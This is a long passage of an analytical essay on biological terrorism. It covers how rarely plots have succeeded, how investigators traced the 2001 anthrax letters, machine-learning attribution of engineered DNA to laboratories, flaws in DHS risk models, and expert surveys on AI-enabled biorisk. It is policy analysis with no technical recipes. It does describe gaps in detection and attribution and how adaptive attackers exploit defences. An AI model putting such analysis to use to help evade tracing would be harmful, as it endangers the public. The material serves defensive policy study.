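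If, for illustration, only one abandoned plot in ten became public, the 32 known ones would represent 320. A successful large attack would be much harder to miss, although investigators might mistake a small one for natural disease. The record is therefore fairly reliable evidence of how rarely groups have succeeded on a large scale, but unreliable evidence of how often they have tried or decided against it. This matters for deterrence because a successful threat would lead someone to drop a plot quietly.

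### Lack of skill or fear of punishment

Bergen uses this history to argue that American leaders exaggerated the danger after 2001. The anthrax letters convinced President Bush's circle that terrorists had begun to use weapons of mass destruction, and Vice President Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Fear that Iraq would arm al-Qaeda helped cause a war that killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The war also created the alliance between al-Qaeda and Saddam's former officials that later made crude chemical weapons. Ordinary weapons were deadlier. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

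Bergen does not expect terrorists' failure with biological weapons to last. He attributes it to high barriers, which he thinks artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, which lets scientists build or redesign organisms, will lower. Militant groups have always attracted educated people. When he and a colleague examined 79 terrorists behind five major attacks, they found that all the masterminds had university degrees. Terrorists also seem quick to adopt useful tools. The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for anything biological.

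He gives more weight to the warnings this time because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since company leaders can be wrong about terrorism just as easily. His point about barriers is stronger. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, take a similar view in calmer terms. They warn against exaggerating the threat but think that new technology and the example of the Islamic State could make a mass-casualty attack more likely over time.

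Bergen's argument implies that the long run of failures is not evidence that threats work. Aum released its product on a city in 1990, as soon as it thought the product was ready, and would have killed people if it had known how to make a biological weapon. In November 2026 Marshall and Juelich made this objection in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Police and security officials often told them that Aum had money, laboratories and scientists and still failed, so the risk must be overstated. They reply that its scientists may have lacked the right knowledge, and that the cult's secrecy and internal politics kept it from using what they did know. Danzig's findings support them. Aum's chief biologist had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria, and its leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

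The objection correctly explains why the releases harmed nobody, but it doesn't cover the whole record. The cult paused for two years because it feared the police, not because of technical failure. Difficulty and deterrence also overlap. According to Bleek, Asahara came to believe that Americans had talked up biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time, and the cult put its effort into sarin. Failure had lowered his expectations of biological weapons, which is what dissuasion is meant to do.

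Lack of skill cannot explain the restraint of trained biologists. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". Most of these scientists presumably hold back because they don't want to kill anybody. Some of the few who might want to may fear losing their careers and their freedom, and the ordinary threat of prosecution could deter them.

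This is only partly reassuring. Suppose that about 240,000 people have earned such doctorates since 2001 and none has carried out a mass attack. The true share who would do so could still be as high as one in 80,000, by a standard statistical rule that sets the upper limit at three divided by the number of people observed. That is more than ten times the one in a million used earlier to illustrate the apocalyptic residual. If a million people had the same ability, that share would mean about a dozen attackers.

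## Tracing an attack to its source

Prosecution can deter a scientist only if he thinks investigators would find him, and a threat to retaliate works only if the victim would know whom to strike. Investigators may have to establish whether the outbreak was deliberate, who released the agent, and who helped.

Each finding depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If investigators have an 80 per cent chance of recognising an attack and then a 75 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, they have a 60 per cent chance of tracing the attack, the figure in the earlier table of invented numbers. If they would then find a hidden sponsor one time in three, the sponsor has a 20 per cent chance of being found.

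### Recognising an attack

Doctors diagnosed the first people to fall ill from the anthrax letters in September 2001 with spider bites and other ordinary complaints. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains that investigators had reason to suspect terrorism only by luck, because two men who worked in the same Florida building happened to go to the same hospital, where doctors found anthrax in their lungs. By then, about two weeks had passed since the sender mailed the first letters.

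Signs of a deliberate attack include a new or engineered agent, unusual symptoms or patterns of illness, and a credible threat, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). To trace the source, investigators also need early samples, a record of how the disease spread and reference material to compare with the samples.

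Laboratory evidence alone rarely settles whether an outbreak was deliberate. An engineered microbe may have escaped by accident, and an attacker may use an unmodified strain, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did. A genetic sequence can help show where a microbe came from, but not whether anyone intended to release it. To establish intent, investigators need evidence such as a threatening letter, an intercepted conversation, a purchase record or a witness.

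### International investigators and COVID-19

A country that cannot investigate an outbreak itself, or whose findings others would not trust, can turn to the United Nations. Since 1987 the Secretary-General's Mechanism has allowed the UN to send a fact-finding mission when a member state alleges the use of chemical or biological weapons. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The UN had used it three times, always for chemical allegations, when the NTI collection appeared in 2024, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues gave the same count in August 2026. The 2013 mission to Syria confirmed that someone had used sarin, but it had no mandate to identify who.

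Yassif, Korol and Kane point out in the NTI collection that a government needs strong evidence to make a credible allegation. This is awkward because governments request missions in order to get evidence.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the source of any outbreak can be hard to establish, whether or not it was an attack. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. The main dispute is whether it passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory, neither of which would be an attack. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to get early data and samples from China, largely without success. In 2021 it set up an advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, and by early 2023 it had abandoned the planned second phase of its own investigation. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the origin as still contested more than six years after the virus emerged.

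No institution had clear responsibility for investigating the origin of COVID-19. The WHO is best at dealing with natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism needs an allegation of deliberate use. NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a small permanent team in the Secretary-General's office that could examine any serious outbreak of unknown origin. An assessment could then begin without anyone accusing a government. The team could not by itself obtain samples that a government refuses to share, however, and China's refusal to share them was a large part of the difficulty with COVID-19.

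Tracing the origin of COVID-19 is in one respect harder than tracing most attacks would be, because a country that has been attacked usually controls its own hospitals and samples and wants to know who was responsible. The pandemic is a better guide to outbreaks that begin where the government cannot or will not investigate.

### The anthrax letters

The United States was well placed to trace the 2001 anthrax attacks because it controlled the evidence, wanted an answer and could afford a huge investigation. After the first death, the FBI and postal inspectors formed a task force that worked on the case for seven years. According to the Justice Department, investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on it, interviewed over 10,000 people on six continents and examined more than 1,000 possible suspects.

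Scientists quickly established that the letters and the first victim's blood contained the same strain of anthrax, Ames. It came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland had kept it and shared it with other laboratories around the world. The strain therefore suggested that the anthrax in the letters came from a laboratory, but not which one. In the early years the task force did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or an individual had sent the letters.

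Ordinary forensic work was slow. The letters had passed through a sorting office in New Jersey that served 625 street mailboxes. The FBI swabbed 621 of them and took almost a year to identify the one the sender had used, opposite Princeton University. Investigators compared the letters with pages from photocopiers near every known laboratory that held the virulent strain and found no match. A trace of human DNA on one envelope came from an FBI technician. In August 2002 the FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army laboratory, became widely known.

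The most important lead came from mutations in the bacteria, which made some colonies look unusual when scientists grew spores from the letters. Contractors developed tests for four of these mutations, and the FBI ran the tests on Ames strain samples it had collected from laboratories in the United States and abroad. In 2007 the task force concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a single flask at Fort Detrick, RMR-1029, which Bruce Ivins had created and looked after. This finding cleared Hatfill, who had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask.

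The rest of the case against Ivins came from police work. Investigators checked the alibis and laboratory records of everyone who could have reached the flask or material from it. Ivins had worked alone late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. The vaccine programme he had spent his career on was in trouble, and the attacks revived it. Post offices in and around his home town had sold envelopes from the same batch as the sender's. He had also given the FBI questionable samples from his flask. In February 2010, about a year and a half after Ivins died, the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

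The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review its methods. The resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The reviewers agreed that it was the Ames strain and had not been genetically engineered. They found the genetic results consistent with descent from Ivins's flask, but thought the link "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock, a possibility the FBI had not explored rigorously. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way.

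The reviewers found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed. This somewhat weakens the case against Ivins, because the Justice Department had ruled out other people with access to the flask partly because they lacked the skill. Late in their work, the reviewers learned that samples from an overseas site, where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax, had given inconsistent traces of Ames DNA. They asked for a fuller review of that evidence. They were not asked to judge whether Ivins was guilty, and they did not assess the police evidence.

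Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), re-examined the genetic tests in *Anthrax* (2014). They found that the tests were generally valid, but that the FBI had no common framework for its four contractors and that one contractor had skipped a key check. One test failed to detect its mutation 43 per cent of the time, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. The FBI could therefore have missed a matching flask in another laboratory. In 2007 an FBI team recommended experiments to find out whether the mutations might occur elsewhere, but nobody carried them out (PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*). GAO took no position on Ivins's guilt, which experts, including many of his former colleagues, still disputed (CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014)).

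The genetic and police evidence together make a much stronger case than either would alone, though no court ever tested it. An investigation that takes seven years can still send somebody to prison, and that prospect could deter a scientist with a career and a family, but it is far too slow for most kinds of military retaliation. If the FBI is right about Ivins, a government that had retaliated because of the Islamist slogans would have struck people who had nothing to do with the letters.

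### Guessing the laboratory from the DNA

If somebody has engineered an organism, the way they did it gives investigators further evidence of its source. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their choice depends on their training, habits and available materials. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis et al., 2020) calls the sum of these choices a "methodological signature".

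Researchers have trained computer programs to recognise such signatures using records from Addgene, a repository through which laboratories share plasmids. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Each record contains a plasmid's sequence and the name of the laboratory that deposited it, so a program can learn from most of the records and then guess which laboratories deposited the rest.

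*Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) used about 42,000 sequences. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) used 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. It grouped laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into a single category, which left 1,314 possible answers. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) matched stretches of DNA without machine learning. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of a public competition in 2020, in which 299 teams worked on the data that Alley and colleagues had used.

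| Method | First guess correct | Right laboratory among the first ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner (Crook and colleagues) | 82% | 95% |

These programs can also help to rule laboratories out. With the best earlier method, investigators would have needed a list of 898 laboratories to be 99 per cent sure of including the right one. Combining the four winning entries cut the list to 177. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a newer program, PlasmidGPT, which other researchers trained on more than 153,000 plasmids and published in 2026. It can recognise patterns linked to particular laboratories and help to design DNA.

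The scores would probably be much lower in a real case. Such a program can identify only laboratories in its data, and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely absent from public repositories such as Addgene. If there were an even chance that the attacker's laboratory was in the data, the competition winner's first guess would be right only about 41 per cent of the time. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that the datasets would have to be ten to a hundred times larger to cover these laboratories.

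Alley and colleagues say that 70 per cent accuracy is not conclusive and that investigators using such tools should rely almost entirely on human experts. They had not tested their program on whole viruses or bacteria, or on the work of somebody trying to hide. The scientists in the Addgene data were sharing their work openly and had no reason to hide. Crook and colleagues warn of a "gulf" between the competition and practical use. They also found that for three of the four winning programs, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by more than 23 percentage points on average, which matters to a government deciding whether to act on a "90 per cent" match.

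Alley and colleagues also tried to identify each plasmid's country of origin with a simpler program. It distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84 per cent of the time and named the right country for 76 per cent of the foreign ones. But more than half of the plasmids came from the United States, and the program did worse on countries that had deposited few. North Korea and any secret military laboratory have presumably deposited few or none.

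Even a correct attribution identifies the source of a design, which may not be the attacker. Laboratories share plasmids through Addgene for other scientists to build on, so one group's design can turn up in another group's work.

DNA designed by an AI model normally carries no record of its origin. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) added a hidden mark to the output of two such models. They detected it in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent for ordinary DNA. The mark can identify the model but not its user, and it is present only if someone has built it into the model.

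### Finding out who helped

Indirect deterrence depends on a sponsor expecting the victim to discover its role, so if a government secretly supplied the weapon, identifying the people who released it is not enough. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, examines how likely such a discovery is. They found that over a decade of terrorist attacks, investigators usually identified the group behind those that killed many people. Investigators did so for 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major American ally.

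Lieber and Press then considered how a victim would trace the group to its sponsor. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one sponsor. Among the sponsors, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They concluded that a government could not expect to stay anonymous if it gave a group a nuclear weapon.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons. The attacks in the data were presumably mostly bombings and shootings, which leave a crime scene and often a dead or captured attacker. After a biological attack, the only evidence at first may be patients who fall ill days later in different places. The argument's last step also depends on nuclear material being scarce, whereas laboratories in many countries hold dangerous microbes. Even if investigators identified the attackers, there might be no state behind them.

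A laboratory match can also mislead investigators about who ordered an attack. The FBI traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a flask that belonged to the US Army, but it did not conclude that the Army had ordered the attack. American investigators could question the staff, read their emails and search their homes. A foreign government with the same genetic evidence but no such access would have needed informants, intercepted messages or financial records to tell an official operation from a crime by one employee.

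Part of Lieber and Press's argument still applies. If investigators identify a known group that has a sponsor, they will suspect the sponsor whether or not it supplied the microbe. A government that supports terrorist groups therefore has a reason to keep them away from biological weapons.

### How much tracing deters

Gregory Lewis, who used to lead a biosecurity research group at Oxford, estimates in the NTI collection that effective attribution would reduce future biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 per cent. He guesses that the chance to attack secretly accounts for about half of the motive for seeking the weapons, and that attribution could remove at most half of that, which gives the upper figure of 25 per cent. He admits that he is speculating, but he shows his steps, so readers can substitute their own numbers.

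Lewis's figure is modest because attribution threatens only attackers who want to stay hidden. It adds nothing against a government that uses the weapon openly in desperation, or against an attacker who wants the credit, as he thinks terrorists usually do. That may be true of terrorism in general, but the Rajneesh leaders, Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters all hid their biological attacks. If later attackers do the same, better tracing could matter more against non-state actors than Lewis suggests, provided they have something to lose.

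Even imperfect attribution can help deter attacks. Attackers who want to stay hidden have to spend time and money on secrecy, which may leave them with a less effective weapon, and they cannot be sure what investigators can detect. Lewis calls this "deterrence by difficulty". It works best if a government demonstrates some of its methods and keeps others secret.

The standard of proof also depends on the victim. Lewis notes that the United States can retaliate on evidence that convinces only itself. A weaker country has to persuade allies, courts or public opinion, so it needs stronger evidence, which it must be able to publish. He expects more from intelligence work that exposes secret programmes, because exposure can also deter a government that wants to build a weapon in secret and then threaten others with it openly.

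The political scientist Yelena Biberman is more pessimistic. In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, she argues that genetically engineered weapons would be "nearly impossible to deter", partly because victims might never be able to trace them. She cites a count of at least 69 maximum-security laboratories that are open, under construction or planned. Of the 27 countries with such laboratories, only one has effective oversight of research that others could misuse.

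These figures show how hard it is to monitor laboratories before an attack. They are weaker evidence that investigators would fail after one, when they would have samples, patients and a strong reason to search. The plasmid studies also suggest that engineering can leave clues that a natural strain lacks, at least when the data already include the laboratory responsible.

### What the United States can do now

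The Belfer study by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues finds that the United States in 2026 can detect known pathogens, but only through fragmented and poorly funded systems. The country has no reliable way to recognise a dangerous organism unlike any known one, and no national system for comparing genetic data with police and intelligence records. FELIX, a research programme of the intelligence agencies, showed that investigators can match engineered organisms to laboratories, but the government has not turned it into a working service.

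In some ways, tracing an attack is getting harder. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, most of it from grants that paid for disease monitoring and laboratory testing. A court has blocked the cuts to those grants in 23 states and the District of Columbia while a lawsuit continues. The United States has also left the WHO and recalled health staff from abroad, which makes it harder to get foreign samples and data.

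Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also describe a conflict between the police, who want to preserve samples as evidence, and health officials, who want to share them quickly to save lives. The government has a protocol for settling such disputes, but no single federal authority oversees it. In 2022 the Biden administration set a goal of assessing any biological threat within a week of getting a suitable sample, whereas the anthrax investigators took six years to trace the spores to the flask.

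Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to turn FELIX into a permanent service, with a library of engineering signatures from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They also want the government to publicise its ability to trace attacks, so that attackers expect to be caught. But doing so before it had that ability would be the kind of empty boast that Ouagrham-Gormley warns about with vaccines. Attackers can read the published list of gaps, although they cannot know what the intelligence agencies can do in secret.

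## Risk models and expert estimates

The risk of an attack is hard to quantify because attackers can study a country's defences and plan to exploit the gaps. A terrorist can switch to another city when the first strengthens its defences, whereas the location of an earthquake does not depend on how well a city has prepared.

The simplest threat models multiply the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Engineers who use this method for machines can count how often pumps fail, but analysts of terrorism have to guess how often people will decide to attack. Those people may wait to see what the defender has done before deciding.

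### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In April 2004 President Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio, carried out the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment for DHS, completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 agents by expected deaths so that the government could decide which research and medicines to pay for.

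The method came from studies of nuclear reactor safety, in which engineers trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of a review that DHS requested, gives the clearest public account of how DHS adapted the method. The analysts divided an attack into 17 stages. The first covered how often a group would attempt an attack. Later stages covered its choice of target and agent, how it obtained and prepared the agent, several chances for the authorities to stop the plot, and whether anyone detected the release.

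At each stage, experts gave every possible outcome a probability, which could depend on earlier outcomes. A complete route through the stages is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. The analysts multiplied this by the expected number of deaths and added up the results for each agent, one of which had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 30,000, it would add 0.000003 expected deaths to the agent's total.

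In 2008, the review committee objected mainly that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events. Experts estimated the probability that a terrorist would pick a particular agent as they might estimate the probability of a valve sticking. The committee thought that such probabilities should be "outputs of analysis", calculated from what the terrorist wants and can see. If scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the 2006 model would show more deaths from each attack, but terrorists in the model would be no more likely to choose it. They would also be no less likely to choose an agent after the government bought a vaccine against it.

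Five members of the committee explained the objection to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They argued that the method would have made the September 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small probability that al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center by a small probability that it would use aircraft. This argument is less convincing than the main objection, which is that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change. Any single detailed scenario is improbable, but the model adds all the scenarios together, so describing an attack in more detail does not by itself lower the total.

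The committee also found mistakes and false precision. If a group keeps attacking after one successful attack, and each new attack has a 90 per cent chance of evading the authorities, the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 attacks. The formula in the 2006 assessment gives 1.25, and Battelle's replacement gives 91. For some diseases, DHS used detailed epidemic models that needed data nobody had. It also reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total, without giving the total. The committee pointed out that if cheap detectors and fast quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published shares would change.

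The National Research Council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that only one of the alleged errors was real and that it had not affected the results. It added that a simpler scoring method, run alongside the main model, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking. But two methods can produce similar rankings because they share the same assumptions, so this does not answer the objection about terrorists' choices.

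The department's better reply was that its intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving any probabilities, so the figures already accounted for an intelligent adversary. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had accepted at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. The reply is a reasonable defence of the figures as a forecast, as long as nothing changes. But the government wanted the assessment to help it choose defences, and a judgement about what terrorists will do against today's defences may be wrong as soon as the government buys new ones. The analysts would have to repeat their judgements for every purchase under consideration.

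### What a defence is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the attacker's choice. Attack A has a probability of 0.6 and would cause a loss of 100, while attack B has a probability of 0.4 and would cause a loss of 80. The defender can buy a defence that cuts the loss from A to 20 but has no effect on B.

Suppose an attacker chooses attack A with probability 0.6 and attack B with probability 0.4. A causes a loss of 100 and B a loss of 80, and a defence against A would cut its loss to 20. If these probabilities are fixed, the expected loss is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 without the defence and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 with it, so the defence seems to save 48. If the attacker instead looks at the defences and always picks whichever attack does the most damage, he picks A when it is undefended, for a loss of 100, and switches to B when A is defended, for a loss of 80. The defence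 then saves only 20.

In both versions somebody always attacks. Including deterrence means giving the attacker a third option, doing nothing, and a reason to prefer it, because an attacker who only wants to cause damage will always choose some damage over none. The model could assume that he values an attack at the loss it causes, minus a penalty for the years of work, the risk of arrest and whatever retaliation he expects. This penalty is much like the loss side of the decision rule for states and groups.

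| Attacker | Loss without the defence | Loss with the defence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 92 | 44 | 48 |
| Always picks the worst attack | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| May do nothing; trying costs him 50 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| May do nothing; trying costs him 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| May do nothing; trying costs him 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cost of 50, both attacks are worth making, so he moves from A to B as before. With a cost of 90, he gains 10 from A and loses 10 from B, so he chooses A until the defence makes it no longer worth making, and then gives up. With a cost of 110, he never attacks, so the defence saves nothing.

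If the attacker's cost is 90, as it is for the group facing strong defences in the earlier table, stopping him takes both a threat and a defence. This holds only if the cost is between 80 and 100, so the same defence may decide whether he attacks or make no difference, depending on a number the defender can only guess.

A government that fears heavy retaliation probably belongs near the bottom of the table, while a group that cares little about punishment and risks only its own time and money belongs further up. If analysts use one set of probabilities for all attackers, they average together ones who would react very differently to the same defence.

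DHS's 17 stages included the frequency of attempts, but as a rate that experts supplied, so neither a threat nor a defence could lower it. The committee told DHS to delete that stage, which it considered a distraction. Deleting it would simplify the model, but would also leave no place for the possibility that a threat persuades somebody not to start. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, observe that deterrence has no role in safety models for engineered systems but is important in security. That may partly explain why deterrence is so easy to leave out of models that descend from reactor safety.

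### Models in which the attacker chooses

The committee suggested three ways to make terrorists' decisions a result of the model. One was a decision tree, which keeps random events such as a technical failure but lets the attacker choose at the points where he would really have a choice. Another was an optimisation in three moves, and the last was game theory. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes the three moves. The defender first invests in defences that are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the attack that does the most damage. The defender then limits the damage, using only what it bought beforehand. In symbols, the defender looks for

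min over d, max over a, min over m, of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

where d is the set of defences, a is the attack and m is the emergency response. To solve it, the analyst works backwards. For every combination of defence and attack, she finds the best response. For every defence, she then finds the attack that remains worst, and finally she chooses the defence whose worst attack does least harm.

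Whether the model lets the attacker choose can change what the defender should buy. Suppose that, for the same money, the defender in the example can spread its effort and reduce the loss from A to 60 and from B to 50. With fixed probabilities, spreading gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56, which is worse than the 44 from protecting only against A. If the attacker chooses, spreading gives a loss of 60, which is better than the 80 from protecting only against A. The best purchase tends to be protection against the most likely attack when probabilities are fixed, and protection that leaves no attack much worse than the rest when the attacker chooses.

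Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, developed the decision-tree idea with West Point colleagues Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley in a January 2010 paper, *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. Their defender-attacker-defender model begins with the government's investments. The attacker then makes his choices, chance determines whether his plan works and whether anyone detects it, and the government responds. They tried the model on a bioterrorism problem with invented data. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions like natural hazards can produce the wrong ranking and "may underestimate the risk". In the example above, fixed probabilities likewise put the remaining loss at 44, when an attacker free to choose could cause 80.

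The paper applies the idea to hostile states as well as terrorists, which is sensible up to a point because both can watch and adapt. But they differ mostly in what they stand to lose, and an attacker modelled as only maximising damage has nothing to lose. To distinguish a government from a cult in the model, an analyst would have to specify what each would lose by attacking and give each its own option of doing nothing.

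DHS had already made the strongest criticism of such models in its reply to the committee, which was that they assume the terrorist knows which choices will kill the most people. Biological attacks involve many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and the department admitted that its own models, after years of development, could not always predict the results. A realistic model would use the terrorist's own beliefs about what an attack would do, and nobody has good data on those beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo's harmless releases in Tokyo support DHS's criticism, because the cult's leaders believed their product worked. A model that assumed a perfectly informed attacker would have predicted far more harm.

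The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Barry Ezell, who had helped DHS poll other specialists for its reply, and several colleagues defended the use of probabilities. Ezell and Collins (2010) answered the new model directly in *Response to Parnell, Smith, and Moxley*. Ezell's group argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether they concern terrorism, natural hazards or machines.

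Brown, who had also served on the committee, and Cox replied that an attacker may know what the analyst thinks. If experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, an attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the first two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the last two because they will probably fail. He would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Another attacker may trust the experts and try whatever they ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

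Brown and Cox then show that secrecy does not solve the problem, because an attacker can do research. In their example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose now, he will choose B, so the defender should put everything into defending against B.

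But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which still has a 30 per cent chance of working. Protecting heavily against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The better choice depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing the defence that holds up best across the range of probabilities the attacker might end up with.

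They also draw a more doubtful conclusion, that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat. They reason that an attacker who can find out whether each of the two attacks would work attacks only when he knows that one will, which happens 72 per cent of the time, instead of always. By their own figures, though, an undefended country would expect 720,000 deaths from this attacker and 600,000 from one who has to guess, because the well-informed attacker never fails. Giving attackers accurate information helps only when it makes an attack look less promising. The same condition applies to Ouagrham-Gormley's proposal to publicise how hard biological weapons are to make.

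Real attackers can do more than move from A to B. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, a paper by RAND researchers, lists other options, such as hiding from a defence, attacking it directly, or accepting the losses it causes and carrying on. The plotters who gave up on poison built bombs instead, and a model limited to biological attacks would count that substitution as a success for the defence.

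### Three surveys of experts

Data on past attacks are scarce, so people have often asked experts for estimates instead. Three surveys asked about quite different events, which partly explains why their results differ.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Typical answer | States separated from groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar | 85 security experts | A biological attack anywhere in the world within ten years | Average 32.6%, median 20% | Only for nuclear attacks |
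| Boddie and colleagues | About 60 specialists | A large biological attack within ten years | Average 57.5% | Not in this figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts and 22 forecasters | A human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people, as a yearly risk in 2028 | Median expert 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with more capable AI | Not in this figure |

Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey on proliferation threats to 132 people in late 2004 and early 2005. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) describes them as experts whose opinions he valued and stresses that the survey was not a scientific poll. The 85 who replied included Fred Iklé, Lawrence Freedman and Rolf Ekeus. Their average estimate of the risk of a biological attack was well above the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

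Lugar's respondents disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear attack. Of the 82 who estimated the risk over the next five years, six put it at or near zero and nine put it at 50 per cent or more. Most respondents thought a terrorist was more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack in the next ten years. Lugar did not report the same comparison for biological weapons, although the difference between states and non-state groups arguably matters just as much there.

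Other writers soon misreported the survey's results. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a university research laboratory that re-examined the survey, quotes a 2005 paper that presents the averages as the probability of attacks on the United States, although Lugar had asked about attacks anywhere. Readers of that paper would have thought the experts far more worried about attacks on the United States than they were.

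By 2015 nobody had used a nuclear weapon and there had been no large biological attack, though chemical attacks had killed people in Iraq and Syria. The absence of a large biological attack does not show that the 32.6 per cent estimate was wrong, because at that level of risk the most likely outcome was still no attack.

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, wanted to know how much security risk legitimate biological research creates, which depends partly on how likely anyone is to use a biological weapon. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. This often brings a group's answers closer together, but estimates of the chance of a large attack within ten years still ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. The average of 57.5 per cent therefore describes the group poorly.

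The third survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), examined how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute recruited generalist forecasters with good records and experts in biology and biosecurity. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate of that risk as 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

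Most of the experts did not expect AI to do that well until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already reached the mark on a test in 2025, so by their own reasoning the higher figure already applied. They also thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could undo most of the increase, bringing the median back down to about 0.4 per cent. Both controls work by blocking attackers.

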